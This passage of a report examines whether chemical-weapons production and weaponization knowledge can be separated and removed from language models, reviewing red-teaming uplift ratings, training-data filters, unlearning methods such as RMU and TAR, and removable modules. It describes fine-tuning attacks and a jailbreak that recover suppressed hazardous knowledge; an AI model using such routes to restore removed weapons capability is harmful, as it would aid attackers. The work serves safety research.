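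Its evidence on chemistry comes from expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they receive. They worked mostly with an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards, and developed scenarios for catastrophic attacks. They then rated the model's help, or uplift, from 0 to 4:

- 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search;
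- 1 means a rudimentary synthesis of published work, as from a junior specialist;
- 2 means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time;
- 3 means guidance comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist;
- 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

Two of the chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The biology experts gave a median of 2. Scores ranging from 0 to about 3 among so few chemists are weak evidence about the typical case. Each score also covers a whole scenario, so an expert who found the model excellent on synthesis and useless on dissemination could give the same score as one who found the opposite.

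The reviewers' comments are the closest thing to a breakdown by stage. Across the exercises, they found the model very strong at choosing scenarios, operational tradecraft and logistics, which are closer to planning an attack than to chemistry. They also found errors of scale and guessed figures for yield and dose. Yield belongs to production and dose to weaponization, so the model was unreliable on both sides of the proposed boundary. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. A non-expert may therefore get less help than an expert's score suggests. But the comments pool biology and chemistry, so they can't show where a chemical attacker would benefit most.

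The automated tests don't fill the gap, because all three that Anthropic used for CB-1 concern viruses or DNA. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also list only biological results for weapons, though they have a short section on chemical risks. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, and again noted its uncertainty. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red-teaming for cybersecurity and biology, but not for chemistry.

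In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR points out that the decision depends on human-intensive evaluations. The review is about the higher threshold, CB-2, but decisions about known chemical weapons depend at least as much on such evaluations, because there are no automated chemistry results to compare with the few expert opinions.

Anthropic names no industrial chemicals in its account of the chemistry red-teaming, and its CB-1 threshold may not cover them. A chlorine attack could kill many people without being catastrophic in the company's sense. If so, a model could make such attacks easier and still fall below CB-1. The example constitution by Sharma and colleagues has the same gap.

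Reports of actual misuse don't help much either. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* lists the seven areas of harm covered in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. They include biological misuse and conventional weapons, but not chemical weapons. Perhaps few people try to use Claude for chemical attacks, or perhaps questions about industrial chemicals look so ordinary that nobody flags them.

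## Whether the categories separate in training text

A developer who has decided what to remove still has to find it in the training data. Training datasets contain billions of documents, so a program has to do nearly all of the sorting. Outsiders can seldom check how well this would work, because most developers keep their training data private. Apertus, a family of language models from Switzerland, is an exception because its training data is public.

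### What a list of names finds

Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, built a full-text index of 8.6 trillion tokens of the Apertus training data, a little over half of the total. The work took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the models, so other developers presumably have enough to do the same.

One of their searches, for chemical weapons material, counted the documents that contained at least one of 17 terms taken from a book on chemical warfare agents. The list includes phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, some rarer agents, and a few explosives. It omits chlorine but includes glycerine and nitric acid, which have many ordinary uses. The search found 2.96 million English documents. Judging by the speed and duration of the indexing, the English part holds roughly five billion documents, so about one in 1,800 matched.

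Glycerine, nitric acid and hydrogen cyanide had exceptionally high counts. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues write that most mentions of such common chemicals would not be in instructions for making weapons. They give no count to support this, but it is hard to doubt. Glycerine is in soap and cough syrup. Hydrogen cyanide has industrial uses and a history as a weapon, but it also comes up in writing about smoke from house fires, the stones of some fruits and the chemistry of comets. The English part of the index also consists mostly of web pages that a classifier had rated as educational, so it is probably less harmful than the web as a whole.

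The search found about 1.5 million more documents in seven other languages, including German, Italian and Spanish. A few rare terms with almost no use outside weapons appeared there in substantial numbers, so a developer who filters only English text would miss some of the most relevant material.

A chemical's name shows what a document is about, but both boundaries depend on what the document explains. A search for "phosgene" would return both a patent for a plastics process and a manual on gas shells. Adding a weapons term to the search works no better than adding a synthesis term. Searching for "phosgene" with "shell" or "casualties" would find memoirs, museum pages and disarmament reports, but miss a technical text on how gas spreads.

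A name search is still useful as a low-compute first step, provided that a better method checks the results. In O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter, a classifier cleared nearly half of the late-stage documents that a word list had flagged. For chemistry, the best public evidence on such classifiers comes from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported an attempt to filter text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. They compared five kinds of classifier, some in more than one version:

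- A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each document together with a written constitution and flagged anything that broke the rules.
- A much smaller model did the same job after fine-tuning on labelled examples.
- Two models tried to predict the document, one of them specialized in harmful text. If the specialist did much better, the document was probably harmful.
- A simple statistical program called FastText judged each document by its words and pairs of words.
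- A string search measured how densely a document used names from a list of hazardous terms.

The researchers had no labeled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It produced the harmless examples by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A version of the model without refusal training produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

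They scored all the classifiers except the string search by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are really harmful. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The large prompted model did best with 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came next with 0.94.

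Chen and colleagues scanned the whole training collection with the small model because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over all of it would have cost too much. They tried three filters: the small model alone, the small model with the list of names as an additional flag, and a two-step filter that also used the large model. They then trained new models from scratch on the filtered text, adding text from a larger pool so that each filtered model saw as many examples as its unfiltered counterpart.

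The two-step filter failed, even though it included the classifier with the higher F1 score. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. Adding the list of names did not consistently improve the results either. The researchers suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a model can learn to recognize it from labelled examples. Both explanations are plausible. A model's answer to an exam question is short and covers one subject, while a web page may mention a hazard halfway through an article about something else.

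They chose the small model alone. At the threshold they highlight, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. To correct for the 25% that guessing would give, Chen and colleagues define a relative score:

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25) / (accuracy without filtering − 25)

= (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25)

= 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was 2.9 percentage points smaller than the unfiltered model's, which is the reported 33% reduction.

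The relative score is the fairer measure, but it is unstable here because the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing. Each accuracy figure has a margin of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 41%. The unfiltered model also had little hazardous knowledge, so the experiment can't show how the same filter would affect a model that answers most of the questions correctly.

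Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology after filtering, though they had expected the chemistry and biology to decline first. Results for mathematics were noisy. The researchers read some of the flagged documents and thought the classifier was right to flag them. This is decent evidence that a developer can filter out weapons-related science as a whole without badly damaging a model's knowledge of neighbouring fields.

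This result doesn't show whether a classifier can separate production from weaponization. One classifier flagged chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear text together, and the published result is a single WMDP score. WMDP has far more questions on biology than on chemistry, so the entire drop in the score could have come from biology. The constitution also may not have required the classifier to distinguish production from weaponization. In the example that Sharma and colleagues published, both are classed as harmful for the most dangerous agents, and training on rules like those would not reward a classifier for telling them apart.

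### Ten documents about phosgene

A developer who wants separate classifiers needs separate labels for them, and someone has to decide those labels. The table shows labels for ten kinds of document about phosgene, based on the full definitions of production and weaponization knowledge. The documents are imagined, and the labels are judgements. "Disputed" means that two careful people could apply the same definition and disagree.

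| Document about phosgene | If production knowledge goes | If weaponization knowledge goes | Source of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent for a plastics process | Remove | Keep | None |
| Textbook chapter on industrial chemistry | Remove | Keep | None |
| Safety data sheet | Remove | Disputed | Toxicity figures |
| Accident report | Disputed | Disputed | What failed in the plant; how far the gas went and whom it hurt |
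| Emergency plan for a chemical plant | Disputed | Disputed | Storage arrangements; who is at risk |
| Toxicology review | Keep | Disputed | Relation of exposure to death |
| Hospital treatment guide | Keep | Keep | None |
| History of gas warfare | Disputed | Disputed | Wartime factories; weapons and tactics |
| Treaty text | Keep | Keep | None |
| Military manual on gas munitions | Keep | Remove | None |

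The production boundary clearly removes three documents and leaves three in dispute, while the weaponization boundary clearly removes one and leaves five in dispute. The production boundary is therefore somewhat easier to apply, as its proponents would expect, but it removes more of what honest users read. It also keeps the munitions manual, even though that is the only document on the list that few people would miss.

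The accident report, the emergency plan and the war history are disputed under both boundaries, so a developer who switched boundaries would still have to argue about them. People also write these documents to prevent or commemorate deaths, so mistakes in either direction matter. The toxicology review again raises the problem of dose-to-casualty estimation, because its subject is clear but its figures have two uses.

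The narrow versions of the two removal positions avoid most of these arguments because they hardly affect the ten documents. A rule against improvised production and evasion of purchase controls would probably remove none of them. A rule against munitions knowledge and attack plans would remove the manual and perhaps a few pages of the war history. Both rules would be harder to apply to some other documents, such as a forensic report on a makeshift laboratory.

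Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, drew a similar distinction among ordinary web pages, separating those that discuss a harm from those that promote it or give instructions for it. Their five categories of harm include violence and illegal activity but not chemical weapons. Two experts independently labelled 491 pages and then discussed their disagreements to refine the guidelines. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good agreement, but even with written guidelines the experts disagreed about a fair number of pages.

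When prompted to identify harmful pages, GPT-4o found 79% of those the experts considered harmful, and 87% of the pages it flagged were harmful. It did worse on hate and violence, where it found 61% of the harmful pages, and 73% of those it flagged were harmful. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that merely report an incident, which also caused most of the false alarms from a smaller classifier they trained. A chemistry filter would probably make the same mistake with war histories and news of chlorine attacks. In the web collections that Mendu and colleagues examined, 3.4–10.6% of pages discussed a harm and 2.1–4.1% promoted one, so there are many pages that a filter could misclassify.

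The comparison is not exact, because Mendu and colleagues judged pages partly by their attitude. If a developer wants to remove knowledge rather than offensive tone, a classifier that learned to detect approval would miss a munitions manual that promotes nothing but teaches readers how to build a weapon. It would also wrongly flag a forum post that celebrates a gas attack but contains no useful information.

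### Filtering passages instead of whole documents

Some of the disputes arise only because the developer has to keep or discard a whole document. A 400-page history of gas warfare may have ten pages on how the shells worked, and the rest may cover politics, factories, medicine and the soldiers' experience. Neither keeping nor discarding the whole book is a good choice, but the developer may be able to make a good decision about each page.

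Documents that experts have labelled as hazardous also contain a mix of hazardous and harmless sentences. In the WMDP biology forget set, the keyword score that Lee and colleagues used for token inoculation marked from 25% to 86% of the sentences, depending on the threshold. Neither figure is the true share of hazardous sentences, and chemistry could look different. The wide range suggests that a collection like this has no obvious cutoff between hazardous and harmless sentences.

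*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, from early 2026, tests a finer method. A classifier scores every token using the words on both sides, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The developer can then either mask the loss on flagged tokens or remove them. Either way, the model isn't trained to predict those tokens, and the surrounding text stays in the training data. Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens in the model's input, while removal replaces them with a meaningless placeholder, so the model never sees them.

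Rathi and Radford had reason to think that short passages matter. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from English web pages that quoted a few French sentences. A filter applied to whole documents would have either missed those quotations or removed a lot of good English with them.

The models the researchers had the resources to train were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so as a test case they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, which is closely related. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

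The researchers labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Another model described the features in words and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, and the label could then spread to neighbouring tokens so that whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" would count. The researchers used these labels to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run, then scored the full collection with it. It achieved an F1 score of 0.89 on test documents, against 0.94 for a similar classifier that judged whole documents.

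Token filtering nevertheless worked better than document filtering. Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical and biological articles, where higher loss means the model predicts the text less well. At the same medical loss, the model with token filtering predicted biology better than the model with document filtering. To match their largest model with token removal at medicine, an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing that the filtered model used. For document filtering, thefraction was about 1/30. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology but had no effect on subjects less related to medicine.

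Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a smaller benefit from filtering tokens instead of documents. They also tried to remove medicine from models of up to about one billion parameters, trained on educational web pages. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to fine-tune a filtered model until it predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 2.16 times as much text as the document-filtered one. Rathi and Radford's results imply a ratio of nearly nine for a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

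The results from Glarou and Jaggi also make token filtering look less precise. For the same pair of models, token filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 3.04 and on biology questions by 1.01, while document filtering raised them by 1.27 and 0.44. Token filtering therefore removed more knowledge of both subjects, in roughly the same proportion. Rathi and Radford provide better evidence on precision because they tried a range of thresholds, whereas this comparison uses one setting for each method. The advantage of token filtering seems real but may depend a good deal on the classifier and the settings.

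Glarou and Jaggi got the strongest resistance to fine-tuning from their own method. During training on filtered text, they regularly made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. For the largest model, an attacker needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with document filtering alone. The loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, less than with token filtering. But the method needs a classifier to label the medical documents first, so a developer who used it for chemistry would face the same sorting problem.

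For the phosgene documents, token filtering should help most with the war history, where a developer could remove the pages on shells and keep the rest of the book. It could also help with the accident report under the production boundary, because the description of the plant is usually in its own section. Token filtering would make removing both kinds of knowledge, or changing the boundary later, more practical because one document could carry several labels. The developer might not need token-by-token labels. Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse, so chemists could label sentences as production or weaponization, and a classifier trained on those labels could label the tokens.

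Token filtering can deal with documents that contain both kinds of text. It would help much less with the toxicology review, where a single sentence on lethal exposure can be used both to set a safety limit and to estimate casualties.

The medical test was also easier because medicine and biology, though they overlap, are different subjects with partly different vocabularies. A text on making phosgene and a text on attacking people with it are about the same chemical, so a classifier would have to distinguish them by what the writer explains about it. That may be manageable for munitions, which have their own vocabulary, but harder for dispersion. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random to imitate a poorer classifier, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then performs worse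 overall. Rathi and Radford also warn that this kind of filtering is difficult for dual-use information, where a developer cares more about what the model does for its users than about what it knows.

### A calculation with a million documents

Even a good classifier can make a poor filter if the text it looks for is rare. Suppose a name search finds a million documents that mention the three industrial chemicals, and that 5,000 of them (0.5%) contain weaponization knowledge and 400,000 (40%) contain production knowledge. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has published a count.

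A weaponization classifier with 95% recall finds 4,750 of the 5,000 documents and misses 250. Its false-positive rate is the share of the other 995,000 documents that it flags by mistake. At a rate of 2%, it wrongly flags 19,900, so its precision is 4,750 / (4,750 + 19,900), or 19%. At 0.1%, it wrongly flags 995, and its precision rises to 83%.

| Filter | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Precision |
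|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization, 2% false positives | 4,750 | 19,900 | 19% |
| Weaponization, 0.1% false positives | 4,750 | 995 | 83% |
| Production, 2% false positives | 380,000 | 12,000 | 97% |
| Production, no errors at all | 400,000 | 0 | 100% |

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, a classifier with a 2% false-positive rate and 95% recall would have an F1 score of 0.96, the same as the best one in Anthropic's synthetic test. Among the million documents, its F1 score would be about 0.32. Chen and colleagues don't give the proportions in their synthetic test, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a high score on a small, evenly balanced test is weak evidence of how well a classifier will work where harmful text is rare. A developer would need to measure the false-positive rate on real documents, and would need many of them to distinguish 2% from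 0.1% with any confidence.

Searching by name first reduces false positives. Without that step, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about five million documents in a collection the size of the English part of the Apertus index. However, the filter never examines documents that avoid the names.

A weaponization classifier is unlikely to flag a patent by mistake and much more likely to flag accident reports, emergency plans and toxicology reviews, so the false alarms would be spread unevenly. If the million documents included 30,000 of these safety and toxicology texts, and all 19,900 false alarms fell among them, the filter would remove two thirds of them but only about 2.5% of the whole collection. Developers who check only the total share removed, or only general exam scores, could easily overlook this.

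The production filter does most of its damage through correct removals, because most of the documents it correctly removes are ordinary industrial chemistry. Its excellent precision is therefore the wrong measure here. A perfect production filter would remove 400,000 documents, about 16 times as many as the imprecise weaponization filter removes in total. Better classifiers can't reduce that number, because it follows from the definition of production knowledge.

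The production filter also leaves more behind. With 95% recall, it misses 20,000 documents on production, four times the number of weaponization documents before filtering. It would need a recall of about 99.94% to miss only 250, as the weaponization filter does. How much a model learns from the remaining documents depends on how repetitive and detailed they are, but it will probably still learn about a standard industrial process that 20,000 documents discuss.

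Token filtering would reduce the damage under either boundary. If we also assume that production passages make up a quarter of each document on average, a perfect token filter would remove as much text as 100,000 documents contain. That is still about four times as much as the careless weaponization filter discards by removing whole documents.

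## Whether the categories separate inside a trained model

Li and colleagues unlearned biology and computer security but not chemistry, where they were less sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to a model's general abilities. Many later researchers have also left chemistry out. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026), for example, describe WMDP-Chem but measure forgetting only on the other two subjects.

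No published experiment seems to have tried to remove production knowledge about chemical weapons while keeping weaponization knowledge, or the reverse. Even with perfectly labelled documents, a developer might not be able to remove only one, because a model may use the same weights for both. The rest of this section relies on experiments with other subjects and on a few that treat hazardous chemistry as a single category.

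### RMU and what it removed

RMU, Li and colleagues' own method, trains a model with two losses. One pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random target, and the other, the retain loss, holds its activations on harmless text steady. For Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, they applied both losses at the seventh layer and changed only that layer and the two before it. They trained for a few hundred batches of text, alternating between biology and computer security. The size of the target, c, was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B but 300 for the larger Yi-34B, and the weight on the retain loss, α, was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B but 350 for Yi-34B.

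The first release of the paper described a method called CUT, which steered activations towards those a novice might have. After more tests, Li and colleagues concluded that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and that the direction didn't matter. They replaced the novice direction with a random one and renamed the method RMU. RMU makes the signal at one layer so large and meaningless that later layers can't use it, without looking for where the model stores virology.

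The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Hazardous computer security | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| Hazardous chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
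| Introductory virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Introductory computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores on hazardous biology and computer security fell close to chance, while the overall exam score hardly changed. Most of the unintended loss was in the harmless subjects closest to the hazardous ones. Two of the three models scored no better than chance on introductory virology, while college biology scores fell by five points or less.

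Chemistry served as an accidental control. Its scores fell by three points at most, so RMU can remove hazardous biology without also removing hazardous chemistry. But production chemistry and weaponization knowledge are much more closely related than those two subjects. Industrial phosgene chemistry probably relates to phosgene's use as a weapon roughly as introductory virology relates to bioweapons, and RMU did worst at separating virology from bioweapons.

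Some of the apparent removal was also shallow. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the computer security forget set, its score on the hazardous questions recovered. They acknowledged that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers, but they thought this matters less for a company that keeps its weights private and can unlearn just before release. The removal held up better in two other tests. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations could recover little of the missing knowledge, and an automated jailbreak that had worked on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps still produced gibberish after 2,500.

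### Experiments that did unlearn chemistry

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested several methods on WMDP-Chem using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It calls the aim "weaponization knowledge restriction", but WMDP-Chem also covers synthesis and purification, so the experiment targeted both of this report's categories.

The paper's new method, TAR, prepares a model for fine-tuning attacks. During training, it repeatedly simulates a 64-step attack, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text stay uncertain. A separate retain loss protects other abilities. The researchers tested each chemistry model with 24 real fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

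| Method | Unrelated MMLU subjects, % | WMDP-Chem, % | WMDP-Chem after attacks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 67.5 | 50.0 | 45.7 |
| LLMU | 67.0 | 30.1 | 44.3 |
| RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |

RMU lowered scores on hazardous chemistry close to chance and barely lowered them on unrelated subjects, so the worry about general ability that held Li and colleagues back looks overstated, at least for this model. Fine-tuning then restored nearly all of the lost hazardous chemistry performance. TAR withstood the fine-tuning attacks but lowered scores on unrelated subjects by almost 12 points, which few developers would accept.

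The maximum entropy method, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly across possible next tokens in hazardous text, cut the biology score from 70.5% to 33.2% but did not lower the chemistry score. Hazardous chemistry may be harder to isolate, or the chemistry forget set may have matched the questions less closely, but one result isn't enough to tell which.

The retain score leaves out MMLU subjects related to the one being removed. That is a sensible way to measure general damage, but it omits the neighbouring chemistry that matters most here. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) has the same gap. It removed biology, chemistry and computer security one after another, and its combined score for forgetting and retention stayed above 0.87, while most competing methods fell to 0.65 or lower. But its harmless questions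 came from language and social science, which a model could answer even if it had forgotten all its chemistry.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also used Zephyr-7B in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*. They report that its WMDP-Chem score fell from 48.6% to 28.3% with RMU and to 23.9% with their own method. Their method finds passages in which a model makes unsupported claims, traces the neurons most responsible, and turns those neurons down. It isn't obvious why this should find accurate chemistry, and they concede that choosing accurate content for removal needs a separate signal. They have not released their code, and they report the spread between runs for biology and computer security but not for chemistry. Their only measure of harmless knowledge is the overall MMLU score, which fell by about one point.

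None of these experiments reports WMDP-Chem scores by category, but the question counts allow a rough inference. Of the 408 questions, 118 cover production knowledge, 65 cover weaponization knowledge and 225 cover neither. This inference assumes that Llama-3-8B began at 47.8% in every category. The model answered about 195 questions correctly before RMU and about 112 afterwards.

If RMU had left the deployment questions untouched, the model would still have answered 31 of them correctly and would have needed 81 of the other 343 (24%) to reach its total, which is about what guessing gives. If RMU had left the production questions untouched, the model would have scored only 19% on the rest, which is below chance. The published total is therefore compatible with the complete survival of weaponization knowledge, but harder to reconcile with the complete survival of production knowledge. This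 calculation assumes equal starting scores, which nobody has checked, and mainly shows that a single total is weak evidence of which knowledge was removed.

### Why a low score can mislead

A developer could also get a low score without removing anything. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reduced Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous computer security from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting activations while the model ran. The weights did not change, so all the knowledge was still in the model. Its MMLU score fell by less than a point.

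Poorly matched examples cause a different problem. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes difficulties with the WMDP forget and retain sets, especially in biology, and suggests that the sets differ in many ways besides hazard. A method can therefore reach a low loss by learning those other differences without unlearning the hazardous knowledge. This would be a serious risk for phosgene. If the weaponization examples were mostly old military manuals and the production examples mostly modern patents, a method could learn to damage the model's handling of old military prose. The training loss would be low, but the model might still answer a plainly worded question about casualties.

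The forget set may not contain the knowledge that the test measures. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget texts for longer words from the correct WMDP answers and found at least one for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of computer security questions. Many of the matches were coincidences. Li and colleagues supplied no forget set for chemistry, so anyone who wants to remove chemistry knowledge from a model has to assemble one and check whether it covers the questions.

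Current models also contain much more chemical knowledge than the ones in these experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives WMDP-Chem scores of 78.2% for GLM-5.3 and 77% for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 is 53 points above guessing, while Llama-3-8B was about 23 points above it before unlearning. The report cautions that a high score does not demonstrate an ability to make or use chemical weapons. Still, a stronger model has more knowledge to remove and more general chemistry from which to reconstruct it, so the older results may make removal look easier than it now is.

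### Teaching the boundary with examples

Most unlearning experiments use a retain set that is far from the forget set. A developer who wants to remove only some knowledge about a chemical would need harmless examples that are close to what is being removed. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested whether such examples help. Their topics were historical events and public figures, and they report most fully on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster.

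The researchers listed 25 facts to forget for each topic and asked about each fact in three ways. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, a reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, and an indirect question leaves out the name, so the model has to work out what is meant. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any version of any question.

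Peleg and colleagues arranged the facts to keep in 16 tiers by closeness to the topic. The nearest tier held facts about the shuttle Challenger unrelated to the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. More distant tiers covered the loss of another shuttle, Columbia, then other accidents and missions. They also asked questions that shared only a word with the topic, such as one about the ocean trench called Challenger Deep, or only its sentence patterns.

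The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a narrow dataset, which had direct questions and a simpler retain set, and then on their full dataset, SUITE. The table compares the results. GradDiff, NPO, PDU and JensUn are existing methods that differ mainly in how they penalize the forbidden answers. The researchers developed JensUn++ themselves.

| Method | Facts still revealed, narrow → SUITE, % | Other questions answered, narrow → SUITE, % |
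|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16 → 4 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 → 12 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 → 36 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| JensUn | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
| RMU | 100 → 100 | 46.9 → 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 4 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |

The original model revealed every fact and answered 51.1% of the other questions. Better examples improved forgetting for every method except RMU, and retention for every method except NPO. In several cases, changing the data made more difference than changing the method would have.

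Training on the narrow dataset did the most damage to the nearest tier. The original model answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle itself. After unlearning the disaster, the models answered between 0% and 16%, although some did almost as well as before on more distant subjects. A developer who removed knowledge of phosgene as a weapon, with only encyclopedia articles as the retain set, should expect similar damage to what the model knows about phosgene in plastics factories. A better retain set would include industrial uses of phosgene and other gases, and ordinary uses of words like "shell" and "cloud".

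RMU looks particularly unsuitable for this. After RMU training on SUITE, the model gave only 8% of the facts in response to direct questions, but 96% in response to reversed ones. That is consistent with Li and colleagues' choice of a retain set very different from the forget set, and suggests that RMU can suppress a broad subject but can't separate closely related material within it.

The experiment is encouraging for the other methods, but it used a small model and 25 discrete facts per topic. The facts about a shuttle accident can be listed, and Peleg and colleagues could put each fact they used in either the forget set or the retain set. Nobody can list everything that helps a person estimate casualties from a gas, and much of it is ordinary toxicology that the retain set would also have to contain, including some facts about phosgene.

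### Removable modules

Unlearning is an attempt to separate knowledge after a model has mixed it together. A developer can also control where the knowledge goes during training. In selective gradient masking, which Igor Shilov and colleagues described in 2025, hazardous text updates only a designated part of the weights. The developer can then delete that part, which Anthropic calls a "removable slice". The resulting model should resemble one trained on filtered data, but the developer can also keep a copy with that part intact.

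Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several categories at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), is the removable-module research that Anthropic's post summarizes, and it came from a collaboration between Anthropic and the company AE Studio. Each layer of a standard language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes one token at a time and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. GRAM adds a few smaller MLPs beside it, one for each dual-use category. The output of the whole group is:

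output = core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Training treats the two kinds of text differently:

- On general text, the core learns. In some batches the program also switches on one random module, so that the core gets used to working both with and without modules.
- On text from a dual-use category, the core and that category's module work together to make the prediction. The module always learns, and the core learns only some of the time.

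Anthropic's summary describes the general weights as temporarily frozen while the model learns from dual-use text, but in the main experiment Roland and colleagues let those weights learn from about half of the dual-use batches. Using a larger share of the batches this way makes the model better at the dual-use subject but leaves more knowledge of that subject in the general weights after the module is removed.

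The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four categories: virology, computer security, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Roland and colleagues measured five of them in most detail: the core alone and the core with each module individually. Training a separate filtered model for each of these five would take five times as much compute.

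Results are reported as a compute ratio. If a model predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training, its ratio for virology is 0.6. An ideal system would score about 1 on subjects it should keep and 0 on those it should lose. GRAM came close to data filtering on both. Turning on more modules did not make it worse at the subjects already enabled, even though it had never trained with all the modules on.

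GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered models did, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering was durable in biology. A method applied after training lost most of its effect. The simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text for each subject, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more would recover some of the removed knowledge.

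The pattern held at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models retained the permitted subjects and fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed ones. The exception was GRAM at 5 billion parameters, which departed from the trend on virology when it was supposed to keep that subject. The researchers attribute this to their settings. They trained the largest models only once each, and they measured how well the models predicted text but did not test whether the models could carry out tasks. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any production model.

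Roland and colleagues also warn that when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". The three industrial chemicals look like such a case.

### Two modules for one chemical

Suppose a developer built one GRAM module for knowledge of how to produce phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and chlorine, and another for knowledge of how to weaponize them. The two modules' subjects would probably overlap more than virology and nuclear physics, which Roland and colleagues separated and which have different vocabularies, methods and journals. Papers on making phosgene and papers on attacking people with it discuss the same substance, the same physical properties and much of the same toxicology.

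Two of their tests are a little closer to this problem. They separated Lisp from the other programming languages, which stayed in the core, even though programming languages share much of their logic. They also trained small models on two million children's stories and assigned a separate module to each of up to 20 story topics. The stories probably share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so separating their topics is more like separating two accounts of one chemical.

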